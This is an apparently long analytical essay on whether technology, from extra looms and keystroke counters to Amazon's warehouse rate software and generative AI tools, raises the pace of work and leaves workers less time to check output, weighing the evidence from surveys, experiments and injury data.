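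Pseudoerasmus attributes the gap mainly to bargaining power. Indian workers struck against larger assignments, even when mills offered higher wages to those who stayed, because more looms per weaver meant fewer jobs. In Mexico, state-backed unions won an agreement that fixed the number of machines per worker. These cases support the view that people decide how far a machine raises the pace of work, though often through conflict. They don't show which assignments produced the best cloth.

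Inspection can still become the bottleneck in a textile plant. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes a plan to add weaving machines and raise output from 700,000 to a million square metres, with no matching increase in inspection capacity. If the same inspectors had to examine all of it in the same hours, they would have 30% less time per square metre. The paper proposes AI-assisted cameras to relieve them. The company only expected this shortage, so the case doesn't show how many more faults hurried inspectors would miss.

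### Clerks whose output a computer counted

In the 1980s, office computers began to count keystrokes and claims and to time phone calls, an early form of the tracking now used in Amazon warehouses. Some of the work they didn't count was checking, so these offices are a test of whether people neglect work that isn't measured.

*Computerized Performance Monitors* (Grant, Higgins and Irving, 1988) compared insurance clerks whose output a computer counted with clerks who were not monitored. The monitored clerks tended to regard quantity as the most important part of their performance, while the unmonitored clerks gave more weight to the quality of service. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. But the study compared what clerks thought mattered, not how many mistakes they made, and the two groups' jobs may have differed in other ways.

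The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined electronic monitoring of workers in *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987). It found that the effects of monitoring were hard to separate from those of the job itself, because monitored jobs were often already repetitive and tightly paced. US law did not require work standards to be fair or employers to consult workers about them, so protection depended largely on union contracts. A clerk without a union had few formal ways to object to a quota that left no time for checking.

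Later research gives less support to the idea that counting makes people produce more. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average, though it did increase stress. This average can hide a shift from careful to fast work, because some studies measure speed, others measure accuracy, and many use a general rating. Still, it suggests that installing a counter doesn't reliably raise the pace of work, and how the employer uses the count probably matters more.

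### What national surveys can show

Studies of factories and offices cover particular workplaces. To see whether work has become more intense across a whole country, the economist Francis Green and colleagues used surveys that ask similar questions over many years. The British surveys ask people how far they agree with the statement "my job requires that I work very hard". According to *Work Intensity in Britain* (2018), by Green, Felstead, Gallie and Henseke, the share who strongly agreed rose from 32% in 1992 to 46% in 2017. Other surveys ask how much of the time people work at very high speed or to tight deadlines.

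These are self-reports, and people's idea of hard work can change. The rise of 14 percentage points is in the share of people who chose the strongest answer, so it doesn't mean that people worked 14% harder.

Green attributes intensification to "effort-biased" technical change, in which new technology raises the productivity of hard-working people more than that of others. If an extra burst of effort produces two more invoices with paper files but six with new software, the employer has more reason to demand that effort, or to pay for it, once the software arrives. Technology can also remove the gaps between tasks, as call-centre software does, and let managers see which workers are falling behind. In Green's British data, reports of intensification were more common in workplaces that had introduced new technology or reorganised work.

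AI drafting tools fit this description if the extra effort goes into starting more drafts, but less well where checking time limits output.

Rival explanations for the speed-up include falling union membership, incentive pay, management policies designed to win more commitment from staff, and targets in public services. Green and McIntosh (2001), in *The intensification of work in Europe*, found that effort had risen fastest in Britain in the early 1990s and much less in some other countries, although computers were spreading in all of them. Technology alone also doesn't easily explain the timing within Britain, where reported effort rose in the early and mid-1990s, levelled off for about a decade and then rose again, while computer use kept growing. Technology probably contributed, but its effect seems to have depended on whether workers could resist a faster pace.

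These surveys make a general rise in the pace of work plausible. None of them measured how well people checked their work, so any claim that they also missed more errors would need separate evidence.

### Seconds per carcass

Inspection time in US poultry plants is unusually easy to calculate because government inspectors stand at a moving line. Under an older system, one inspector could examine up to 35 chickens a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. A 2014 rule introduced the New Poultry Inspection System, in which a single inspector at the end of the line sees up to 140 a minute, or one every 0.43 seconds. The Department of Agriculture let some plants from an earlier pilot run at 175 a minute, which leaves 0.34 seconds per bird.

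The inspector's task changed along with the line speed, because plant employees now sort the birds and remove visibly defective ones before the inspector sees them. Other government inspectors, no longer tied to the line, can take samples and check hygiene elsewhere in the plant. The department argued that this was a better use of their time because nobody can see *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*, bacteria that cause many food-borne illnesses. It also required plants to test for microbes at two points in the process, and predicted that the system would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year.

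The evidence for that prediction was thin. The US Government Accountability Office, in *More Disclosure and Data Needed to Clarify Impact of Changes to Poultry and Hog Inspections* (2013), criticised the department for relying on limited data from its pilot plants. Those plants had also changed several things at once, so even if contamination fell, it would be hard to tell whether the inspectors' shorter look did no harm or whether better sampling and hygiene offset the harm.

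A 2019 rule also let pork plants that adopted a new inspection system exceed the previous limit of 1,106 pigs an hour. In 2021 a federal judge struck down that part of the rule because the department had not properly considered the safety of plant workers. The objection did not concern contaminated meat. In March 2025 the department announced plans for new rules allowing faster lines in both pork and poultry plants.

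Line speed can also differ from the pace of each person's work, because a plant can add workers when it speeds up the line. The *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson et al., 2025) found that workers' risk of strain injuries rose with the number of pieces each person handled per minute, but not with the speed of the line itself. The relevant figure for inspection is likewise items per inspector, which US rules limit for technicians who read Pap smears.

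### How far the comparison with AI goes

Weavers, like programmers running several coding agents, waited for machines to need attention, and when two needed it at once, one stood idle. But a broken thread was visible, and by the late 19th century it often stopped the loom. An AI draft with a false figure looks finished, so watching less closely, which was harmless in a mill, could lead to expensive mistakes in an accounts department.

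People who check AI output may also find it harder to build the skill that made extra looms manageable. Weavers saw many of their mistakes within minutes, and the Lawrence Company kept the same looms, with occasional modifications, until 1867. Someone who approves an AI-written contract may not learn about a bad clause for years, and by then a newer model with different weaknesses will have replaced the one that wrote it. Catalini and colleagues treat human experience as one of the limits on verification, and Silberzahn warns that companies are no longer hiring young people for the entry-level work that used to provide that experience.

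In poultry inspection, the department moved part of the check away from the line instead of asking inspectors to look faster. An insurer that sends out 10,000 AI-written letters from the same template could similarly examine a random sample closely. If 3% of letters contain a certain error, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works here because the letters are alike, so the insurer can correct the rest once it finds a pattern. It doesn't suit a law firm with 50 unrelated briefs, because errors found in a careful check of five may not recur in the other 45, which would go unread.

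## Pace set by software in warehouses and gig work

The mill at Lowell that gave weavers a third loom paid them by the piece, and its managers could tell only roughly how hard each person was working. In an Amazon warehouse, software times each item, compares workers with their colleagues and flags the slowest for discipline. Using software to assign, pace and measure work and to discipline workers is called algorithmic management. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouse workers, warehouses rival call centres as the workplaces where it is most advanced.

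### How the software sets the pace

Much of the public detail about Amazon's system comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 current and former workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The workers had responded to a call for accounts, so their stories show how the system can operate but not how often each problem occurs.

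Warehouse workers who stow, pick or pack goods scan each item, and the software records the seconds since the previous scan. Committee staff saw workstation timers that restarted with every item. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less per item over a whole shift, and time spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a broken machine counted toward that average.

The software also turns the scans into an hourly rate. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages, which is one every six seconds. A packer near St. Louis had a card that allowed 37 seconds per box, from finding the order to sticking on the label. At that pace, packing 80 boxes takes about 49 minutes of each hour and leaves 11 for everything else. The limit was the same for a box of 30 items as for a box of one, which left barely a second per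 item in the larger box. Workers can meet such a target only if easy boxes make up for hard ones, so a run of hard ones can put them behind even when they work just as hard.

Amazon's software also records "unknown idle time" when a worker is inactive or logged off without a valid reason for a total of at least 30 minutes in a shift. In one case from December 2023, it recorded 48 minutes. The worker said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can lead to dismissal.

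Each week Amazon also compares people who do the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is rare. If 100 pickers all work 10% faster, five of them are still in the slowest 5%. In 2020 Amazon applied the rule only to people who worked at half the expected rate or less, which made it much milder. With an expected rate of 300, anyone above 150 would be exempt. The committee could not establish whether Amazon still limits the rule this way.

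The software also directs managers. In at least several warehouses, a program called Apollo lists the audits a junior manager must complete, and managers said they had to concentrate on the slowest workers. In one audit, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items.

Finally, data on workers' pace feed into later targets. In its reply to the committee, Amazon says it bases expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and so asks only for what most people have shown they can do. This keeps targets realistic, but it also resembles the ratchet that Weitzman described in planned economies. When people work faster to stay out of the bottom 5%, their pace raises the team results that Amazon uses to set expectations.

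### Pace and injury at Amazon

In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 4.8 for all US warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average was 5.4. But Amazon ran 168 of the 255 warehouses of that size, so this average largely reflects its own injury rate. The Senate committee compared Amazon with all other warehouses and found that its injury rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

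Amazon replies that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster. Starting from 2019 makes the improvement look larger, because injuries had risen sharply before then. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10%. The rate has kept falling, however, and Amazon reports that by 2025 it was 39% lower in US warehouses than in 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a union coalition's analysis of the 2024 data, still puts Amazon's serious injury rate at nearly twice that of other warehouses.

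Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting steps from the process. If that is right, a parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking it faster, and the fall in injuries would not be evidence that a faster pace of work is harmless.

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring work rates and disciplining slow workers, and injuries fell to 40% below their 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees to find out which of 42 factors had contributed. It credited the pause in discipline with part of the fall, but Amazon had also offered unlimited unpaid leave that spring, and much else changed at the same time. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed, though people who are already in pain may slow down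 and get a warning for it, which would produce the same pattern.

Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check this work, and it reached the opposite conclusion. People who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100. The team suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon now calls Soteria's analysis flawed. But Core AI had no data on the rates workers were expected to meet. It also couldn't follow individuals over time, so it couldn't rule out that injuries had slowed them down.

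The two findings are compatible. A skilled picker may be faster and safer than a beginner, yet still get hurt more often when a target forces a faster pace. Likewise, if the fastest code reviewers at a company catch the most errors, they might still catch fewer with half the time. To measure the effect of pace, a study has to change the pace for the same people or compare similar people under different targets.

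Amazon has tried some changes of this kind. In a 2021 trial at a Washington warehouse, pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and sprains. Their average rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. This suggests that variety matters as well as speed. Amazon said a pilot of forced breaks was ineffective. It turned down Soteria's proposal to add 10 to 15 seconds between the robot-carried shelves that arrive at a workstation, which would have directly tested a slower pace.

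Outside evidence is also mixed. The UIC Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites, 41% of whom reported an injury at work. A co-author told Fortune (2023) that workers who found it hard to keep up were more likely to have been injured. Here too, an injury may have made it harder to keep up. However, 63% of the workers surveyed agreed that Amazon had made safety a high priority. In Washington state, a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the regulator had not shown Amazon's pace to be hazardous.

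*At the Mercy of the Market* (2025) compares Amazon with Walmart. At Amazon, people who worked on consumer orders reported more intense work and more severe injuries than those in its other operations. At Walmart, these differences were much smaller or absent. Since both companies run warehouses for online orders, this fits the view that management decides how much a technology intensifies work.

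### Robots and two kinds of injury

Amazon's robots carry shelves to workers, who used to walk long distances to find goods. This removes some dangerous tasks, but also the walking that broke up repetitive work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) estimated both effects in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, they used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Studies like this usually compare changes at sites with and without a technology. Their triple-difference design adds another comparison, which helps separate the effect of robots from other differences between warehouses.

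Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls that keep people off work. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties. With these changes, a warehouse that had 50 of each would have 30 severe injuries and about 89 non-severe ones. Its total would rise from 100 to about 119 even though severe injuries fell.

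Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that the rise was sharpest during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour as workers elsewhere. Some burned out, and others said they would "zone out", which is a concern in work that requires noticing mistakes.

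Simpler comparisons of robotic and other sites disagree. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a serious injury rate of 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% higher than at other sites. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that caused lost working time. The years differ, and neither comparison accounts for other differences between the buildings. Definitions may matter too, because Amazon looks much safer when a measure leaves out injuries that move workers to other duties. The Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 Amazon workers per 100 had such injuries, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry.

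Companies that adopt AI could misjudge errors in a similar way. If AI prevents some serious failures but hurried reviewers let through more small ones, a count of major incidents would show only the improvement.

### Delivery deadlines

In gig work, an app offers each job, estimates how long it should take and may lower a courier's standing for lateness. Suppose an app promises a meal 20 minutes after the order and the customer lives five kilometres from the restaurant. If the kitchen takes five minutes, the courier can arrive on time at an average of 20 kilometres an hour. If it takes eight, the courier needs to average 25. The last person in the chain has to make up for earlier delays, as a reviewer does when a draft arrives late but the deadline doesn't change. Couriers paid per delivery also have a reason to hurry even when no order is late. This example shows why a courier might speed,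 but not how often couriers do so or how many accidents follow.

Software can also monitor how safely people work. Amazon's branded delivery vans have cameras that detect unsafe driving. Drivers receive tips at delivery stops, and if the behaviour persists, the system notifies the contractor who employs them. A driver who speeds to save two minutes therefore risks being reported through the same technology that tracks the parcels. Amazon's injury rate in its courier and express delivery category was 6.3 per 100 workers in 2023, well below the industry average of 9.7, but this figure mainly covers Amazon's own smaller buildings rather than the contractors' drivers, so it doesn't show that the cameras work. A better test would compare the same drivers on similar routes with different deadlines, with and without cameras.

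### Skipped steps and wrong items

Warehouse workers told the Senate committee that they often skip safety steps to keep up. Amazon's rules require workers to get a second person's help lifting anything between 50 and 100 pounds and to use a step stool for high shelves. Fetching a stool or waiting for a colleague takes time without adding to the number of items scanned, and the colleague who helps also falls behind. These steps resemble checking an AI draft because skipping either saves time immediately and usually has no visible consequence.

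Amazon records errors such as scanning the wrong item, and workers who make too many can face a separate disciplinary process. At one warehouse, managers projected workers' names on a large screen with their error rates and an estimate of what the mistakes had cost. Elsewhere, a worker said managers cared about the numbers even if someone made a lot of errors. An internal chart covering 2019 and the first half of 2020 shows far more warnings for low speed than for anything else. This may mean Amazon puts speed first, or that few people made enough errors to get a warning.

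Scanning partly solves Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of work that an employer can't measure. When each scan shows whether the item is correct, an employer can penalise errors as well as slowness. But scans don't show whether a worker lifted an item safely, and workers reported skipping that kind of precaution.

The evidence here doesn't show whether a faster rate leads to more wrong items, because Soteria, Core AI, and Burtch and colleagues all measured injuries. One of Amazon's management spreadsheets lists each worker's speed and error rate, so the company could check by comparing the same people in the weeks before and after their target rose.

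Injuries are imperfect evidence about errors. Someone who lifts 3,000 boxes in a shift may strain a shoulder even after doing every lift correctly, because the harm comes from repetition, whereas people miss an error in a contract because they don't look closely enough. The reports of skipped lifts and stools are more relevant, but they come from people who contacted an investigation, with no count of how often it happens. They make it plausible that people under a tight target will drop an unmeasured check, but they can't show how many more errors would get through.

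Even good data on order accuracy in warehouses would have to be applied to office work with care. A scanner can alert a picker to the wrong item within a second, but nothing does the same for a false figure in a draft. Accuracy could therefore hold up in a fast warehouse and still fall in an office that set a similar pace.

### Which parts have reached the office

Software that manages people is now common outside warehouses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one, compared with 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad and includes programs that allocate shifts. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) gives a much lower figure for workplaces that use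 software to make decisions affecting employees. The EU's Joint Research Centre has surveyed employees instead of managers, which helps show what people experience but can miss systems they don't know about.

Measurement has spread furthest. The OECD's list includes tools that record working time, completed tasks and work speed, and 67% of firms in the four European countries use some form of monitoring. In the United States, 55% of firms monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response to the survey by the trade union body TUAC. Software that counts merged pull requests or closed tickets can set a programmer's pace in roughly the way an hourly pick rate sets a warehouse worker's.

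Firms also compare workers with their peers, though less widely. The OECD counts leaderboards and automatically set targets as evaluation tools, which 35% of firms in the four European countries use, compared with about 90% in the United States. Tools that sanction poor performance are rarer still. Across all six countries, 14% of firms have them, while 23% have tools that reward good performance. These figures cover every kind of workplace, so the shares for offices alone may differ.

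Software usually doesn't time each task in office work as it does in a warehouse. Parcels are similar and take seconds each to handle, but a pull request can take five minutes or two days to review. Software can't easily set a fair time for each review, so managers set weekly or quarterly goals. This gives office workers more freedom to spend an extra hour on a risky item. Some people paid to rate AI answers are an exception because they have a fixed time per task.

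Workers can also feel pressure to work faster when no software is timing them. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that some Amazon software engineers had likened their jobs to warehouse work. They said managers pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and had become less forgiving about deadlines. One engineer's team was about half its previous size but had to deliver roughly the same amount of code. Amazon said it regularly reviews whether its teams have enough staff.

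These were a few engineers at one company, and they did not describe software that timed each change or issued warnings. Like the pickers, though, they faced a higher target after new technology arrived. A manager can reduce the time available for each review by cutting staff, without using scanners. If a team shrinks by half and still has to review the same number of changes, each person has half as long per change, unless AI frees time by shortening the rest of the job.

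Warehouse rates are also easier for outsiders to examine. A picker can photograph a whiteboard that lists a rate of 250 an hour. By late 2024, four US states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose their quotas. An engineer whose manager expects "more with AI" has no such number to show and may not learn the target until the next performance review.

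## Whether AI assistance is raising the pace of work now

Most office workers have no hourly rate of output that researchers could compare before and after AI arrived, so researchers have watched people at work, asked them about their hours, logged their computer activity and studied time diaries. Some studies show people doing more work per hour, while others show them saving a little time and doing much the same work as before. Hardly any of these studies measured how people check AI output.

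### Eight months at one company

The most detailed evidence that AI intensifies work comes from *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a Harvard Business Review article by the Berkeley researchers Ranganathan and Ye (2026) about their ongoing research. They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company offered subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

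Employees took on tasks that used to belong to others. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers did engineering work, and some people absorbed work that might otherwise have justified a new hire. People also sent prompts at lunch or while waiting for a file to load, which closed gaps in the working day much as the lights in Green's Japanese factory did. Prompts sent in the evening or early morning lengthened the day, which is work extension. People also did more at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI produced another version, or running several agents in parallel. One engineer had expected to work less with AI, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

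The new coders gave the engineers more work to check. Engineers reviewed and corrected their colleagues' AI-assisted work, coached those colleagues and finished their half-complete pull requests. Much of this happened in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of formal reviews would miss it. Ranganathan and Ye warn that overwork can impair judgement and cause errors, but they did not count errors or measure how long each check took.

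The study covers one firm and has no comparison group. A similar company without AI might also have become busier in those eight months, for instance because of a product launch. The article explains well how AI can intensify work, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't report how many employees changed their habits or by how much.

### Targets, norms and self-imposed pace

Ranganathan and Ye mention no increase in output targets at the company, although formal targets are the easiest kind of pressure to document. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes employers that include AI skills in performance reviews or rank employees by how many tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model processes, they use. Meta had such a ranking until early 2026, and its top-ranked employee averaged 281 billion tokens a month. A person's token count rises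 when they generate another draft but not when they read it carefully. Some software companies have told developers to double their output, but none of these studies followed a workplace before and after such an order.

Expectations can also rise without a formal target. At the company in the Berkeley study, people came to expect more speed because they saw how much their colleagues were doing. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". This works like Weitzman's ratchet, except that nobody has to announce the new standard. Some workers may hide their AI use to protect themselves from these rising expectations. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 32% hid it, and the researchers suggest they had learned that finishing faster brings more work.

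Other people speed up because they enjoy it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the Berkeley article, often runs two or three projects at once and feels mentally drained after an hour or two. Willison has also talked to people who are losing sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt".

The source of the pressure affects what an employer can do about it. A cap on output targets would help a reviewer who has to approve 30 changes a week, but not a programmer who starts a third project for fun. That programmer can, however, spend another hour checking without missing a target. Interviews can't fully separate these motives, because people used to a norm may describe following it as their own choice.

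### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Hinds and colleagues provide the only figure for checking time among these studies. In December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on computers or other digital tools. Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, published the results. Several academics co-wrote the report. One of them was Ranganathan, so the report is not fully independent of the Berkeley study.

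Workers estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable:

- 2.3 hours giving it background information
- 2.2 hours supervising its output
- 1.7 hours fixing problems
- 0.2 hours on other tasks, such as cleaning up and switching tools

If the 11 hours don't already allow for this work, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The 2.2 hours of supervision are the closest to what this report means by checking. That would give someone who uses AI for ten documents a week about 13 minutes to check each one, but someone who uses it for 40 just over three minutes. The published results don't include the number of items, so they can't show whether checking time per item has fallen.

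The 11-hour figure also looks high. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), people who had used AI at work in the past week estimated how much longer their work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than an hour and another 31% said one to two hours, so more than half estimated that they saved two hours or less. The Glean survey covered only digital workers and had a larger share of senior people and heavy AI users than the workforce as a whole, which may explain part of the difference.

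Hinds and colleagues also found that 41% of workers sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain. The share was 24% among people who used AI for less than a fifth of their working time and 54% among those who used it for at least half. The 41% figure is a more useful warning than the report's headline figure of 69%, which also counts people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes. But it does not show that workers lacked time to check their work, because automation bias could produce the same answers.

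One result supports the optimistic view that people use the time AI saves them to check its work better. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time giving it background, checking its output and fixing mistakes, compared with 33% among the least successful users. But both success and time are self-reported, so careful workers may judge their own work more favourably.

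### Denser days and longer days

Computer logs avoid some of the problems of relying on people's memory. ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer activity at work, analysed data on 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations from 2023 to 2025. The average workday shortened by nine minutes, to 8 hours 44 minutes, while productive time rose by 19 minutes, to 6 hours 36 minutes. Productive time grew from about 71% of the workday to 76%. If ActivTrak's measure of productive time reflects effort, this is work intensification. But the figures cover all employees, whether or not they used AI, and the share that ActivTrak considered overutilised fell from 12% to 7%.

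ActivTrak makes a stronger claim. It compared the activity of 10,584 AI users in the 180 days before and after they adopted the tools, and found that time on email rose by 104% and time on chat by 145%. ActivTrak describes no comparison group, and people may start using AI when they begin a new job or project, which would also bring more messages. AI tools took up an average of only 0.8% of working hours, about four minutes a day, so they are unlikely to explain a doubling of email time unless ActivTrak's software missed a lot of AI use. ActivTrak also says that every type of activity rose by at least 27%, but its report lists a rise of 5% for collaboration.

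ActivTrak found that daily focus time fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users. This could be a problem for checking long documents, which takes sustained attention. But ActivTrak measured only activity, so its data don't show what people did during focus time, how long they spent checking or how many errors they missed.

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. To estimate each occupation's exposure to AI, they had a language model compare its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people in exposed occupations worked longer. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week, compared with an average week of 35.2 hours.

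The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power or their employers faced strong competition. That fits the view that whoever sets the pace of work decides how to use the time saved. But Jiang and colleagues measured exposure to AI rather than use of it, and their data include only one full year after ChatGPT's release. They also did not measure the pace of work or checking.

Longer hours could even ease a shortage of checking time. In the earlier example of 20 items in a 40-hour week, adding 3.75 hours would raise checking time per item from an hour to 71 minutes. If the target also rises to 25 items, checking time falls to 45 minutes per item, compared with 36 minutes without the longer week. The extra time comes out of the worker's free time, and tired people may check less well.

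### Saved time that did not become extra work

The strongest evidence that AI assistance does not automatically raise the pace of work comes from a randomised experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, tracked activity in the company's programs for six months.

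Access to Copilot reduced email time by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. The experiment is a good reason to distrust ActivTrak's comparison, which had no control group and showed email time doubling. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that people with Copilot still answered as many email conversations as their colleagues and replied somewhat faster.

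Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but they didn't write significantly more documents or spend more time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues conclude that these users had not taken on new responsibilities. They appeared to finish documents 5–25% faster, but the logs don't separate writing from checking, so some of that gain could have come from shorter checks.

The experiment shows more about what individuals do with saved time than about what employers do with it. The median participant with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. A manager has little reason to raise a whole team's target when most of the team lacks the tool, and a new norm is less likely to form. Results were similar among people with more colleagues who had Copilot, which weakens this objection a little. A longer study of whole teams might still find different results.

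Danish records also show little change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on AI use to administrative data on earnings and hours. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release and could rule out changes larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is hard to reconcile with the much larger increase that Jiang and colleagues found in the United States. The gap may be due to differences in workers' bargaining power, or to unpaid evening work, which time diaries can include but official records miss.

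However, recorded hours would not reveal work intensification. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated that AI saved users an average of 3% of their time. It also found that 8.4% of workers had new tasks because of AI, including editing its output, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. Some of the saved time may therefore have gone into checking, but the researchers did not measure how long people spent checking each item.

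*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a Bank of Korea study by Suh and Oh (2026), uses a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers from May and June 2025. The survey asked AI users how much the tools had changed their working time and how their output compared with a level of 100 before AI. They reported an average fall in working time of 3.8%. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which means there was almost no linear relationship. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours.

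Even with a correlation this low, some workers may have turned saved time into more output. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a report. One worker still writes ten reports and finishes in half the time, while another writes twenty and works as long as before. The second worker has converted the entire gain into output, but could truthfully report no time saved. A mixture of such workers and people who gained little from AI could produce almost any correlation.

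The rise in leisure is better evidence, though it was small. Users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on leisure, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A 3.8% saving would be about an hour and a half, so most of the saved time is unaccounted for. Suh and Oh did not measure checking. But if users have time for longer breaks, a lack of time probably doesn't keep them from checking.

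### Medical scribes and patient visits

The evidence from medicine is clearer because hospitals record both time and output. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe between 2023 and 2025. None of the health systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return.

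For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. The time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. The averages hide large differences:

| Clinicians with a scribe | Change in record time per 8 patient hours | Change in visits per week |
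|---|---|---|
| All | −13.4 minutes | +0.49 |
| Primary care | −25.0 minutes | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Medical specialties | −9.9 minutes | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | −2.8 minutes (not significant) | +0.37 (not significant) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −39.3 minutes | +1.94 |
| Attending physicians | −8.2 minutes | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −21.3 minutes | +1.02 |

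A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes of record time. If a visit takes 30 minutes, half an extra visit would use about 15 of those minutes, so roughly a third of the saved time would have gone to more patient care. Primary care clinicians saved more time than specialists without clearly seeing more patients, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved even more and saw almost two extra patients a week. Control over appointment schedules might explain this difference, but the study did not test that.

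These clinicians were not a random sample of doctors. At four of the five sites they chose whether to adopt a scribe, and academic clinicians often see fewer patients than others. In one earlier randomised trial that Rotenstein and colleagues cite, one company's scribe cut documentation time by 9.5% and another's made no difference. In a second trial, a scribe reduced the total time spent on records but not work outside working hours.

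Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes for accuracy, but they did not measure this. Documentation time probably includes reading and correcting the scribe's draft, so the 16-minute drop could mean less typing, less careful reading or both. The study also did not count errors in the notes, so it cannot show whether clinicians checked less in order to fit in the extra visits.

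### A study that could settle the question

Differences in timing may explain part of the conflict. The time diaries end in 2023 and the Copilot experiment in 2024, while the Berkeley researchers watched people use much better tools in 2025. AI may have begun to intensify work only once people could hand it larger tasks. But the newer studies are also less rigorous, which alone could explain why their results differ. The evidence so far makes a faster pace plausible in some workplaces but doesn't establish a general speed-up.

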